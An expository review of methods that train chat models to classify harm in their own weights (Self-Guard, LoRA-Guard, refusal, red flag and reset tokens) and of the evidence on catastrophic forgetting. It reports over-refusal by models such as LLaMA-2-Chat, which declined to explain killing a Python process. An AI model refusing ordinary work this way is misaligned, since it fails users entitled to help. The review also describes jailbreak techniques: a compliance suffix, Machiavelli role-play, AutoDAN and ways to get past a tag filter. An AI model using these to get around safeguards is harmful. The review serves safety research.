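# Built-in safety classifiers in chat models and the risk of catastrophic forgetting

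## What is a built-in safety classifier, and why might it cause forgetting?

A built-in safety classifier is a chat model's own ability to judge harm, using the same weights it uses to converse. Developers train the model to report whether a conversation, or its own answer, is harmful, usually by writing a safety tag, which is a fixed word or token such as [harmful]. A few lines of code then read the tag and either deliver or withhold the answer. This needs no second model and adds no parameters, but the training also changes the weights behind every other answer and may damage abilities unrelated to harm. Researchers call that damage catastrophic forgetting.

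### The chat model and its weights

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users in conversation. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. The calculation uses numbers called weights, or parameters. A small chat model has a few billion of them, most of them in large matrices. The same matrices are used for every answer; developers do not reserve some for chemistry and others for politeness.

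Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) point out in *LoRA-Guard* that such text contains offensive and otherwise undesirable material, which the model can reproduce. The later stages are fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Safety fine-tuning uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, safe answers or harm labels. Its familiar form teaches a model to refuse, but it can also teach a model to write safety tags.

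Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from answering them. *Self-Guard* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the tags [harmful] and [harmless], gives an example from Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. Asked how to get into another person's online accounts, Vicuna declined and explained that this was illegal. When a short suffix told it to start its answer with "Absolutely! Here's", it gave instructions. A prompt that gets around safety training in this way is a jailbreak, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed.

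The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Wang and colleagues give the example of "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a running program. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had extensively fine-tuned for safety, refused to answer on the grounds that it could not explain how to kill any living being, "including Python processes".

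### Three places to put the judgement

We can trace the account question with its suffix and the Python question through each place where a developer can put moderation.

One option is a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The suffix still works on the chat model, which drafts instructions for breaking into the account. The guard model reads the prompt, the draft or both, and if it works correctly, it returns "unsafe" and the user gets a stock message instead. For the Python question, the guard model should return "safe". If the word "kill" causes it to return "unsafe", that is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier labels harmful. A guard model can only pass or block text, so if the chat model has already refused the Python question, even a perfect guard model will pass the refusal on to the user.

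A separate guard model leaves the chat model's weights unchanged but adds a second set. Elesedy and colleagues observe that Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, has 7 billion parameters, as many as the chat model it monitors, so running both doubles the memory required. This is a serious obstacle on a phone, and it is wasteful because both models need much the same understanding of language.

A developer can instead freeze the chat model and add a small number of new parameters for the judgement. The usual device is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Let *W* be one of the model's weight matrices, with *m* rows and *n* columns. Training leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *A* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *B* with *r* rows and *n* columns, so that the adapted calculation uses

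*W* + (α/*r*)*AB*

in place of *W*. Here α is a scaling constant and *r*, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

LoRA-Guard turns the adapters off while the model answers and on while it checks text for harm, with a separate output layer producing the score. The suffix therefore works as well as it did before, and the model drafts the account instructions with its original weights. The adapted model then gives the draft a high score for harm, and the system withholds it. The Python answer gets a low score and reaches the user, but if the original model refused the question, the user gets the refusal. Elesedy and colleagues stress that switching the adapters off recovers the original chat model exactly. That guarantee depends on keeping the adapters separate. Developers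 can also add *AB* permanently into *W* after training, which saves computation but changes the model's ordinary answers too.

The remaining place for the classifier is the chat model's own weights. Full fine-tuning replaces *W* with a new matrix *W*′, which the model uses both to write the answer and to judge it. Wang and colleagues trained a Vicuna model this way and gave it the account question with its suffix. The model wrote long advice that included phishing and keyloggers, then ended with [harmful]. The filter replaces such an answer with prepared text. LLaMA-2-Chat had refused the Python question before, but after this training it listed several ways to stop the process and ended with [harmless], a tag the filter removes before delivering the answer.

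In that last result, the answer itself changed, whereas a guard model or a detached adapter could only have decided whether to show it. The new answers were better, though Wang and colleagues concede that they were not entirely accurate. The training may not account for all of the improvement, because the two runs also used different system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). But if training on harm labels can improve an answer about Python, it can presumably make other answers worse.

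A developer could ask a chat model whether a text is harmful without training it for the task. This adds no parameters and changes no weights, so it avoids the problem, but the judgements were close to useless when Elesedy and colleagues tried it on small models with a plain question. On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with human harm labels, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had a false positive rate of 99%. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion it was 71%, although they counted unparseable replies as "harmful", and those made up 19% of that model's replies. A better prompt or a stronger model might do much better.

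### What counts as forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour caused by training on something new. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, locate the cause in the updates to the parameters: learning the new task moves numbers on which performance at the old ones depended. Unless developers add something to protect the old abilities, the training signal takes no account of them. One protection is replay, the mixing of general training examples into the new data. Another is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. If the original model gives the next token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the fine-tuned model gives it *q*(*t*), the divergence at that point in the conversation is

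Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)],

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part.

"Forgetting" covers several things that can happen separately, and a test for one may miss the others.

*Lost knowledge or reasoning* is the simplest kind of forgetting. After training, the model solves fewer problems or recalls fewer facts than it did before. Researchers usually test for this with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

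*Altered refusals* need not involve any loss of knowledge. LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal to discuss Python processes does not show whether it knew how to stop one, and a multiple-choice test on programming would probably not reveal the problem. A model can also start to comply with requests it once declined. In Self-Guard some of this change is deliberate, because Wang and colleagues encourage the model to answer every query in detail and let the filter decide what to withhold. It would be odd to call this forgetting, but without the filter the model no longer behaves as the original did.

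*Altered tone or format* is the hardest to identify. Answers may become shorter, stiffer or fuller of warnings, or a safety tag may appear where it isn't wanted. Users notice these changes, but the examination score stays the same. A model's internal representations can also drift considerably even when it still performs well on earlier tasks, according to 2022 work by Davari and others that Luo and colleagues cite.

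### Where the warning comes from

The warning about Self-Guard comes from Elesedy and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, LoRA-Guard. In a related-work appendix to the first version of their paper, from July 2024, they name Llama Guard and Self-Guard as the two defences closest to their own. They object to Llama Guard because of its memory use, and to Self-Guard because it fine-tunes the entire model, which "could lead to catastrophic forgetting when fine-tuning on large datasets".

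In the second version, from December 2024, Elesedy and colleagues no longer mentioned large datasets. They wrote only that changing the chat model's weights "allows for the possibility of forgetting". Their short list of changes between the versions (the output layers, the training data, the chat models, and the guard models used for comparison) doesn't explain the new wording.

The two sentences make different claims. The earlier one ties the danger to the amount of data, so it could be tested by training the same model on more and more harm labels and checking whether its other abilities decline. The later one is almost impossible to dispute, because any method that changes the weights could cause forgetting, just as it could improve the model. A developer can't tell from it how likely or how large the loss might be.

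Both versions cite Luo and colleagues in support, but that study is about fine-tuning in general, and none of its tasks involved harm labels. Luo and colleagues trained models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks, one after another, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. Domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse. They set out to compare the effects of model size, architecture and earlier instruction tuning, so the study is better support for "fine-tuning can cause forgetting" than for the remark about large datasets. It also doesn't address refusals or tone.

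The LoRA-Guard paper makes another slip with this citation. Its first version calls forgetting a common drawback of "fine-tuning approaches", which is a fair use of Luo and colleagues. The corresponding passage in the second version refers to degradation from safety fine-tuning and cites the same study, which did no safety fine-tuning. The second version is more cautious about Self-Guard, but the study it cites gives less support for its general claim.

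Neither version measures forgetting in Self-Guard. Elesedy and colleagues did not train a Self-Guard model or include one in their comparisons. Their argument for freezing the chat model hardly depends on that measurement, since a model whose weights have not changed cannot have forgotten anything. But the argument does not show that training the chat model causes forgetting.

Wang and colleagues warned in 2023 that ordinary safety training can cause catastrophic forgetting and over-refusal. They presented Self-Guard as a way to avoid both, and reported that scores on four general benchmarks stayed within 1% of their original values. Their training sets were small, with 7,000 examples in one stage and 894 in the next. The July 2024 warning could still hold for a model that passed this test if it were trained on a hundred times as much data.

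The evidence needs to show whether teaching a chat model to label harm with its own weights reduces its knowledge or weakens its reasoning, changes what it refuses, or alters how it talks to people who make harmless requests. It also needs to show how much training it takes before any of these effects appear.

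## How does Self-Guard teach a chat model to label its own answers?

In *Self-Guard*, Wang and colleagues taught chat models to finish every answer with [harmful] or [harmless], then checked whether the lesson had damaged anything else. They trained three open models of about 7 billion weights each: Vicuna-v1.1, Vicuna-v1.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat. (A 2026 method for reasoning models, also named *Self-Guard*, works differently and starts by adding safety reminders to the prompt.)

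Self-Guard trains the model in two stages, because a model may be able to recognise harm without routinely reporting it. The first stage, tag learning, teaches the model to distinguish harmful from harmless text. The second, behaviour learning, teaches it to write a tag after each answer.

### Tag learning

Wang and colleagues took the labelled texts for the first stage from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores. They used the 3,500 most toxic comments as harmful examples and drew another 3,500 at random from those with a score of zero.

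They then had a language model write a reason for each label, which was included in the prompt. One of the harmless comments is about stealth planes and predicts "an old fashioned dog-fight". The reason given is that the commenter is discussing military technology and isn't promoting violence. A fixed sentence after the reason states the verdict. During training, the chat model reads the comment and has to produce the reason before the verdict. Wang and colleagues expected this to help it with unfamiliar kinds of harm. They had GPT-3.5 check 200 of the reasons. It accepted 187, and they concluded that it had found the other 13 incomplete.

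Toxicity is a doubtful proxy for harm, although Wang and colleagues call the two "conceptually similar". An insult aimed at a politician is toxic but gives nobody a dangerous capability, while a polite guide to phishing provides one without being toxic. Wang and colleagues also used only comments from the extremes of the toxicity scale, which left out the borderline cases where a classifier probably needs the most training.

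### Behaviour learning

Models that had been through only the first stage, tag learning, did not add tags to their answers. Wang and colleagues found this in an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed.

The second stage uses 894 pairs of questions and answers, half of them harmful. Wang and colleagues took 1,200 harmful questions from GPT-3.5 and discarded those that closely resembled one another or the questions in their test set, which left 447. A safety-trained model would normally refuse to answer these, so they used a jailbreak to get answers, the same "Absolutely! Here's" suffix as in the question about online accounts. They then deleted the word "Absolutely" from the answers and put [harmful] at the end of each.

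The 447 harmless pairs came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Wang and colleagues ranked Alpaca's questions by how much wording they shared with the harmful ones and took the number they needed, presumably from the top. If so, the model was trained on questions that sound slightly alarming but have ordinary answers, which should help it handle harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

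Each example opens with an instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers, examine them for harm and add the right tag. The deployed model gets nearly the same instruction in its system prompt. Wang and colleagues wanted tagging to be a habit that didn't rely on the instruction alone, because some jailbreaks are designed to override instructions.

### What the training loss rewards

Both stages use the standard loss for training language models. For a prompt *x* and a target text of *m* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the loss is

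*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁), summed over *i* = 1, …, *m*.

It is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token of the target, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. In behaviour learning the target is an answer *a* followed by a tag *t*, so the sum splits into two parts:

*L* = −log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*t* | *x*, *a*).

The second part trains the classifier. The model judges after seeing the finished answer, which Wang and colleagues consider easier than deciding from the question alone, as it must in refusal training.

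The first part, which trains the model to write the answer, is much longer than the tag. The tag [harmful] takes four tokens and [harmless] takes five. With a 200-token answer, about 98% of the terms in the loss train the model to answer the question, and the rest train it to label the answer.

Half of those answers are harmful, so the training directly makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people can easily get past an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful data. The harmful half of Self-Guard's data resembles such data, with a tag attached. A developer could leave the answer tokens out of the loss and train on the tag alone. That would still change weights the model uses for conversation, but it would no longer teach the model to imitate the sample answers. Wang and colleagues do not report trying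 this.

### Did the training change every weight?

Wang and colleagues trained the model on the tag-learning data once and the behaviour-learning data ten times, in batches of 32 examples, or roughly 220 weight updates in the first stage and 280 in the second. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, started at 10⁻⁵ and fell to 10⁻⁶. They took these settings from LIMA, an earlier study of fine-tuning on small datasets. This is light fine-tuning, and a finding of little damage after 500 small updates may not hold after 50,000.

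Wang and colleagues don't say whether they fine-tuned the entire model, though the first LoRA-Guard paper claims they did. They also don't mention LoRA adapters or frozen weights, so we have to infer the answer from their settings.

Most of the settings suggest full fine-tuning. The learning rate is typical of it, whereas Elesedy and colleagues trained their own adapters at 3 × 10⁻⁴, thirty times higher. Wang and colleagues also used DeepSpeed Stage 3, software that spreads a model's weights and related training data structures across several graphics cards. Developers mainly need this when they train all the weights. Full fine-tuning of a model this size usually takes about 110 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than the 96 on Wang and colleagues' four cards, but it was still possible because DeepSpeed can move the overflow into the computer's main memory.

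The claim about the entire model was therefore probably right.

### How the filter works

The filter delivers or withholds each answer according to its tag. If it finds no tag, it issues a warning. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the user still gets the answer in that case, so anyone deploying the system would have to decide.

Self-Guard adds very little computation because the model writes its verdict in the same pass as the answer. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) proposed an alternative that needs no training but requires a second call for every answer, in which a model, possibly the same one, judges whether the finished text is harmful. Self-Guard has a different drawback, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss. Because the tag comes last, the operator has to hold back the whole answer until the tag arrives, instead of showing the words as the model writes them.

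An attacker could also target the tag by searching for text that makes the model more likely to write [harmless]. Wang and colleagues suggest secret tags as a defence. They trained versions of Vicuna-v1.1 with tag pairs such as "cat" and "dog", or "1234" and "5678", and the attack success rate stayed between 4.70% and 5.75%, compared with 5.20% for the original tags. This suggests that the model can learn to use almost any word as a label. But they did not test whether secret tags stop attacks that target the tag.

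### Results against jailbreaks

The main test, Typical Jailbreak, uses 200 harmful questions. Wang and colleagues asked each model every question once plainly and once inside each of nine jailbreaks, for 2,000 attempts per model. The attack success rate fell from 61.10% to 5.20% for Vicuna-v1.1 and from 57.80% to 7.15% for Vicuna-v1.5.

A system prompt asking the models without Self-Guard training to be helpful, honest and harmless did much less, leaving the rates at 44.00% and 41.85%. The prompt worked quite well on plain harmful questions. Vicuna-v1.5 answered 4.5% of them with the prompt, and 5.0% got through after Self-Guard training. But the prompt mostly failed against jailbreaks. One that has the model play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli succeeded against Vicuna-v1.1 in 91% of attempts with the prompt and 3% with Self-Guard.

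However, the rate before training counts harmful questions that the model answered, while the rate after training counts only answers that got past the filter. Vicuna-v1.5's 7.15% is 143 failures out of 2,000, and Wang and colleagues describe all 143 as answers tagged [harmless]. This rate does not measure how many harmful answers the model wrote and the filter withheld.

The automatic count also overstates the failures. When a user asked how to make intolerant views more widely accepted, the model recommended empathy and careful listening, and tagged its answer [harmless]. The automatic count includes this as a successful attack. Three doctoral students reviewed the failures of Vicuna-v1.5 and the 88 failures of the original LLaMA-2-Chat. After they excluded harmless answers like this one, the two models' failure rates differed by 0.3 percentage points.

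Self-Guard brought no visible gain for LLaMA-2-Chat on this test, because Meta's safety training had already made failures rare. The model failed 88 times (4.4%) before Self-Guard training, and its failure rate afterward was 4.80%.

With behaviour learning alone, without the first stage of tag learning, Vicuna-v1.1 had an attack success rate of 9.75% and Vicuna-v1.5 had 18.85%. LLaMA-2-Chat did slightly better without tag learning than with it, at 4.00%. For Vicuna-v1.1, the 894 behaviour-learning examples account for most of the improvement. The model could probably already detect much harmful content and had to learn to label it.

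### The Wild Jailbreak set

Self-Guard did much worse on Wild Jailbreak, which combines 666 jailbreak prompts collected online with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted in 2023. The average attack success rate fell from 56.13% to 38.15% for Vicuna-v1.1 and from 44.71% to 28.90% for Vicuna-v1.5. The averages conceal a split, as these eight areas show:

| Area | Vicuna-v1.1, before | Vicuna-v1.1, after | Vicuna-v1.5, before | Vicuna-v1.5, after |
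|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 45.15% | 8.48% | 34.55% | 1.36% |
| Hate speech | 56.67% | 3.48% | 49.09% | 2.42% |
| Fraud | 54.70% | 3.48% | 45.30% | 1.21% |
| Economic harm | 61.67% | 49.85% | 49.24% | 29.24% |
| Political lobbying | 67.12% | 82.88% | 60.61% | 73.64% |
| Legal opinion | 55.91% | 78.18% | 38.18% | 59.55% |
| Financial advice | 51.97% | 87.12% | 45.91% | 68.79% |
| Health consultation | 62.42% | 86.52% | 38.33% | 75.00% |

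Wang and colleagues point out that some of the restricted questions are not harmful. The training gives a model no reason to put [harmful] after sensible financial advice. The boundary could also be odd within a single area, such as economic harm. The trained Vicuna-v1.1 tagged a guide to setting up an online gambling site, including licences, as [harmful], but advice on predicting sports results for betting as [harmless].

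They do not comment on the direction of the last four rows. In those areas and in pornography, both trained models had higher rates than the untrained ones. The training may have made the models more likely to answer, as may the system prompt, which asks for detailed help. The counting method may also have raised the rates, if a reply that answers nothing counts as a failure because it ends in [harmless]. The published results can't separate these explanations. If the training did make the models more likely to answer, it changed how they converse, which is separate from whether they label harm correctly.

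Self-Guard's classifier also seems to work on text written by another model. Wang and colleagues could not train GPT-3.5, so they had the trained Vicuna-v1.1 check its answers. In the harmful areas, this lowered the attack success rate by 42.9 percentage points, while OpenAI's own moderation tool lowered it by 4.6. A developer with enough memory could therefore keep the classifier separate by training a copy of the chat model with Self-Guard and using the copy as a guard model, which would leave the original's weights unchanged.

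### The evidence against forgetting

Wang and colleagues tested general ability on the four tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: MMLU, ARC (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (common sense), and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats popular falsehoods). All three models stayed within 1% of their original scores, but the results appear only in a bar chart without exact figures.

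This is evidence that five hundred small updates caused little forgetting, since the losses that Luo and colleagues found show that a test of this sort can detect it.

But the model doesn't compose replies in these tasks, so they would not show a change in its tone. On ARC and HellaSwag, the testing software compares the probabilities that the model gives to a set of prepared options. On TruthfulQA, it measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers. Wang and colleagues did not compare the length, tone or quality of ordinary answers before and after training.

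Wang and colleagues measured how often the models refused harmless prompts before and after Self-Guard training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal rate fell from 34.5% to 16.5%. On 200 harmless Alpaca questions placed inside the Machiavelli jailbreak, its refusal rate fell from 38.5% to 1.5%. The Vicuna models refused few prompts before the training, and their rates changed little. On XSTest, Vicuna-v1.1 went from 6.5% to 5.5%, and Vicuna-v1.5 from 6.5% to 8%.

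Self-Guard training halved LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal rate on XSTest, an improvement its users would welcome. A classifier that only added a tag would not have changed that rate. The leaderboard scores stayed within 1% despite the change, so they can't rule out changes in how a model treats its users.

As with the Python answer, the system prompt may account for part of the change. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained LLaMA-2-Chat to be helpful, honest and harmless, it refused 72% of the XSTest prompts, more than double its usual rate. Self-Guard's prompt asks for helpful and detailed answers, which would tend to reduce refusals, but there are no results for the untrained model with that prompt. It's also unclear whether the refusal rate includes harmless answers that the model wrongly tagged [harmful], which are also refusals to the user.

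### What depends on the filter

Wang and colleagues encourage the model to answer everything, hoping to end the conflict between being helpful and being harmless. The quality of the answers that the filter should withhold then matters a lot, because they reach the user whenever it fails.

The paper's own example suggests that the training can make harmful answers more detailed. When the suffix got the untrained Vicuna-v1.1 to answer the question about online accounts, the model gave only feeble instructions, which were to find or guess the password and then log in. After the training, it set out five methods, including password-cracking tools. This is a single example, and the prompt had asked for detail, but we would expect this effect from training on 447 detailed answers to harmful questions.

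A company that runs the model on its own servers controls the filter. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and read every answer. An attacker would only have to leave out a few lines of code, whereas removing ordinary refusals by the method Chen and colleagues study requires fine-tuning the model on harmful data.

The filter also fails whenever the tag is wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that, at least in theory, there will always be a prompt that draws out a harmful answer tagged [harmless]. They did not test attacks in other languages or in cipher, because models of this size work well in only one language. They also report no attack success rate for the unfiltered answers, so we don't know how much of LLaMA-2-Chat's original tendency to refuse harmful requests survived the training. That rate would be more informative about forgetting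 than a fifth multiple-choice test.

### The enlarged training set

To improve the poor results on Wild Jailbreak, Wang and colleagues added more data to the tag-learning stage. For six of the weak areas, they collected texts from public datasets, including legal reasoning tasks, political posts from Reddit, medical questions and answers, and Swedish parliamentary questions. When texts were short, they joined several together or inserted a forbidden sentence into a normal paragraph. They then wrote reasons and verdicts as before and trained the models further.

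Self-Guard reduced the average attack success rate on Wild Jailbreak from 38.15% to 8.63% for Vicuna-v1.1, from 28.90% to 9.96% for Vicuna-v1.5 and from 36.9% to 4.68% for LLaMA-2-Chat. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same technique to keep an application on its intended topics.

The Self-Guard paper does not report how many examples were added, and it gives no leaderboard, XSTest or Alpaca results for the models trained on the enlarged set. Its two best findings therefore come from different models. The models that stayed within 1% on the leaderboard let through 29% to 38% of the Wild Jailbreak attacks, while those that let through less than 10% have no published test of general ability.

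The obvious problem to check for in these later models is over-refusal. The first training set taught them to object to vicious comments, and the additional data extended this to legal, medical and financial material, much of which is harmless. A model that learned this too broadly would withhold an ordinary answer about a fever or a rental contract. The enlarged set is also the closest that Wang and colleagues came to the large datasets that Elesedy and colleagues warned about in July 2024, and they already had the tests needed to check the models trained on it.

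## What other methods train moderation into the model's own weights?

Self-Guard's model adds its tag after writing the whole answer. Other researchers have trained models to judge the question before answering, or to judge a hidden draft. The timing affects forgetting because it determines how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the training has to change. Judging the question adds one token before the answer, while judging a draft requires the model to learn a new way of answering.

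### Before the answer: refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) start every refusal in the training data with [refuse] and every other answer with [respond]. They use the ordinary next-token loss, so the model learns to predict the tag from the prompt and then write an answer that matches it. The operator can insert [refuse] whenever the model gives that token a probability above some threshold, and can change the threshold to adjust the model's strictness without retraining it.

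The safety data consisted of about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which are acceptable requests that resemble the ones to refuse. Both came from CoCoNot, a dataset built around requests that a model should decline. Only one of its five categories concerns safety. The others include incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal feelings. Jain and colleagues mixed these examples into UltraChat, a general set of roughly 200,000 conversations. Their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ suggests full fine-tuning.

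With the same training data, adding the tags raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940. F1 combines the share of bad requests that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. Refusals of the acceptable contrast requests fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. In the safety category, the model already refused 99.2% of requests without the tags, so there was almost no room to improve. The average score on general tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, went from 61.56% to 61.99%.

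This is good evidence that the tag itself does little damage, but weaker evidence about forgetting. Jain and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained to chat, so there was no finished chat model to damage. The UltraChat conversations also outnumbered the CoCoNot examples by nearly twenty to one, a large amount of replay.

Refusal training had a clearer side effect in another experiment by Jain and colleagues, who trained a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know about. With about 2,000 such refusals and no contrast examples, the model also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of contrast examples, which were answerable questions about dated events, prevented this.

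The tag doesn't fully control the answer either. On XSTest, the model with tags refused 16.4% of the harmless prompts and 90.5% of the unsafe ones. When Jain and colleagues blocked the [refuse] token, those rates fell to 5.6% and 63.5%. The model still refused most unsafe prompts after starting its answer with [respond], so software that read only the tag would have missed those refusals.

A judgement this early can use only the prompt, and jailbreaks work by disguising the prompt. One response is to let the model reason longer before it answers. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a family of methods in which the model outputs a pair (*s*, *y*), where *s* is reasoning about the safety of the request and *y* is the answer. It argues that these methods often need intensive supervision or complicated reward signals.

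### During the answer: red flag tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to signal harm at any point in an answer. They used a reserved but unused token in the model's vocabulary as the red flag. Software reads the flag's probability at each step and blocks the answer if that probability passes a threshold, even if the model hasn't written the flag. The threshold was 0.1% for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 and 1% for Mistral.

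Xhonneux and colleagues built the harmful examples from the training prompts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They collected 32 harmful answers to each prompt by suppressing the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The harmless examples were 5,000 items from Alpaca.

Their loss addresses forgetting directly. It has three parts:

*L* = 3*F* + *A* + 8*H*.

*F* teaches the model to use the flag. Take a harmful prompt *x*, a harmful answer *y* and a randomly chosen position *i* in that answer. If *q* is the probability under the model in training, then

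*F* = −Σ log *q*(flag | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yⱼ*₋₁), summed over *j* = *k*, …, *i*.

Training therefore makes the flag more likely at every position from *k* to *i*. For Llama and Mistral, *k* is 16, which gives the model a few words of the answer to classify. *F* never uses the words of the harmful answer as targets, whereas Self-Guard's loss trains the model to write them.

*A* measures how much training changes the model's predictions after the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues insert the flag at position *i* in a harmful answer and have the trained model predict the rest. The original model predicts the same text without the flag, and *A* is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. It is small if the trained model continues the answer as the original would have. Training aims for this, even though the answer is harmful, because the operator is supposed to block the text and the goal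 is to add a signal while changing as little else as possible.

*H* is the KL divergence between the trained and original models on harmless conversations, and it has by far the largest weight. With *p* for the original model, the trained model's probabilities come first in this divergence:

Σ *q*(*t*) log [*q*(*t*)/*p*(*t*)].

*H* trains the model to match the original model's full set of probabilities at every token, including those of words the original could have used but didn't. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers instead teaches the model to imitate whoever wrote the samples.

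*H* also trains the model not to flag harmless text, because *H* stays low only if the flag is rare there. Suppose that at some point in a harmless answer, the original model gives the unused token a probability of one in a billion and the trained model gives it 1%. That alone adds about 0.15 to the divergence, or 1.2 after multiplying by the weight of 8.

The protection has gaps, which follow from the formulas:

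- The order of *q* and *p* matters. This version punishes the trained model heavily for using words that the original would almost never have used, but only mildly for dropping some of the original's habits. If the original opened half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the trained model always wrote "Sure", the penalty would be log 2, about 0.69. With *p* and *q* swapped it would be infinite. A model could become more monotonous at a modest cost.
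- *H* applies only to the training conversations. Nothing penalises a change in, say, Portuguese poetry unless it also shows up in the Alpaca examples.
- In a harmful answer, no KL term covers the text before the flag.

### Did the red flag loss prevent forgetting?

Xhonneux and colleagues report almost no loss of ability on MMLU and ARC's science questions, though they give the scores only in charts. They also ran 159 harmless prompts, 119 of them from UltraChat, and had a judge model decide whether each reply was the start of a reasonable answer. This is an undemanding test of conversation, because a reply could become much stiffer and still pass.

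The flag worked well against realistic attacks. It stopped nearly all attempts that forced the model to begin with a compliant phrase, and nearly all that requested up to 16 answers to get a bad one. An attack that removed the model's ability to refuse suppressed the flag on Mistral and Phi but not on Llama.

It's less clear that the KL terms are what preserved the model's ability. On Llama, every method in the comparison scored nearly as well as the original model, including one that put the flag at the start of the answer and used the ordinary loss with no KL penalty. Either these tests were too easy to expose the forgetting that the penalty is meant to prevent, or there was little forgetting to prevent. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively test the parts of their method separately.

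They also trained a LoRA adapter, so we can't tell from the result how the same loss would perform under full fine-tuning. At rank 128 the adapter is fairly large, with about 6% as many parameters as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it adapts. Unlike LoRA-Guard's adapters, it stays on while the model writes, because the same calculation produces the flag and the answer. Removing it would restore the original model but also remove the classifier.

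Xhonneux and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 24.1% to 61.0%. Adding the red flag adapter afterwards gave 62.2%, so it did not damage the new skill. Applying the adapter twice gave 59.4%, which may reflect a small loss.

### During the answer: reset tokens

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to start again after beginning an unsafe answer, rather than raise a red flag for the operator to block it. The model writes a [RESET] token and then a safe answer, and the software deletes everything up to and including the token.

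The training has two stages. In the first, the model sees a prompt and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and is trained to continue with [RESET] and a safe answer. As in the red flag method, the loss excludes the unsafe words. The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The model learns to prefer an answer that starts unsafely, resets and becomes safe over an unsafe answer. It also learns to prefer a plain safe answer over one that starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe. DPO includes a KL penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its state before this stage.

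The second stage, DPO, was essential. On safety tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reset in 0.2% of its answers after the first stage and 49.9% after the second. After both stages, it gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data in both stages but without resets. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and judged these answers, so the models may have learned that classifier's particular criteria for harm.

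Deliberate attacks still succeeded more often. AutoDAN, which evolves long role-playing prompts, succeeded in 37% of attempts against the resetting Llama, down from 84%, and in 60% against Gemma, down from 82%.

Some resets are unnecessary. The model once refused a request for a tutorial on spreading fake news with "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", then reset and refused again in more formal language. Resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on the safety prompts, but the model almost never reset in ordinary conversation.

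Zhang and colleagues used 1,367 pairs of answers for safety and 12,260 for general helpfulness. They chose this mixture after finding that equal amounts made the models substantially less helpful without making them much safer. This is a useful warning about the proportion of safety data, though not about the total. They don't say whether they trained all the weights, but the learning rates they tried, none above 5 × 10⁻⁵, suggest that they did.

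Zhang and colleagues tested general ability with MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers in multi-turn conversations on a ten-point scale. Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without. They describe this as no loss of helpfulness, which seems right for Llama, but Gemma also scored lower with resets after the first stage alone, at 4.88 compared with 5.05. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, so resets may have reduced Gemma's general ability slightly or not at all. As with refusal tokens, both models started without any chat training, so the comparison measures how learning to reset affects general ability, not whether it makes an existing chat model forget learned behavior.

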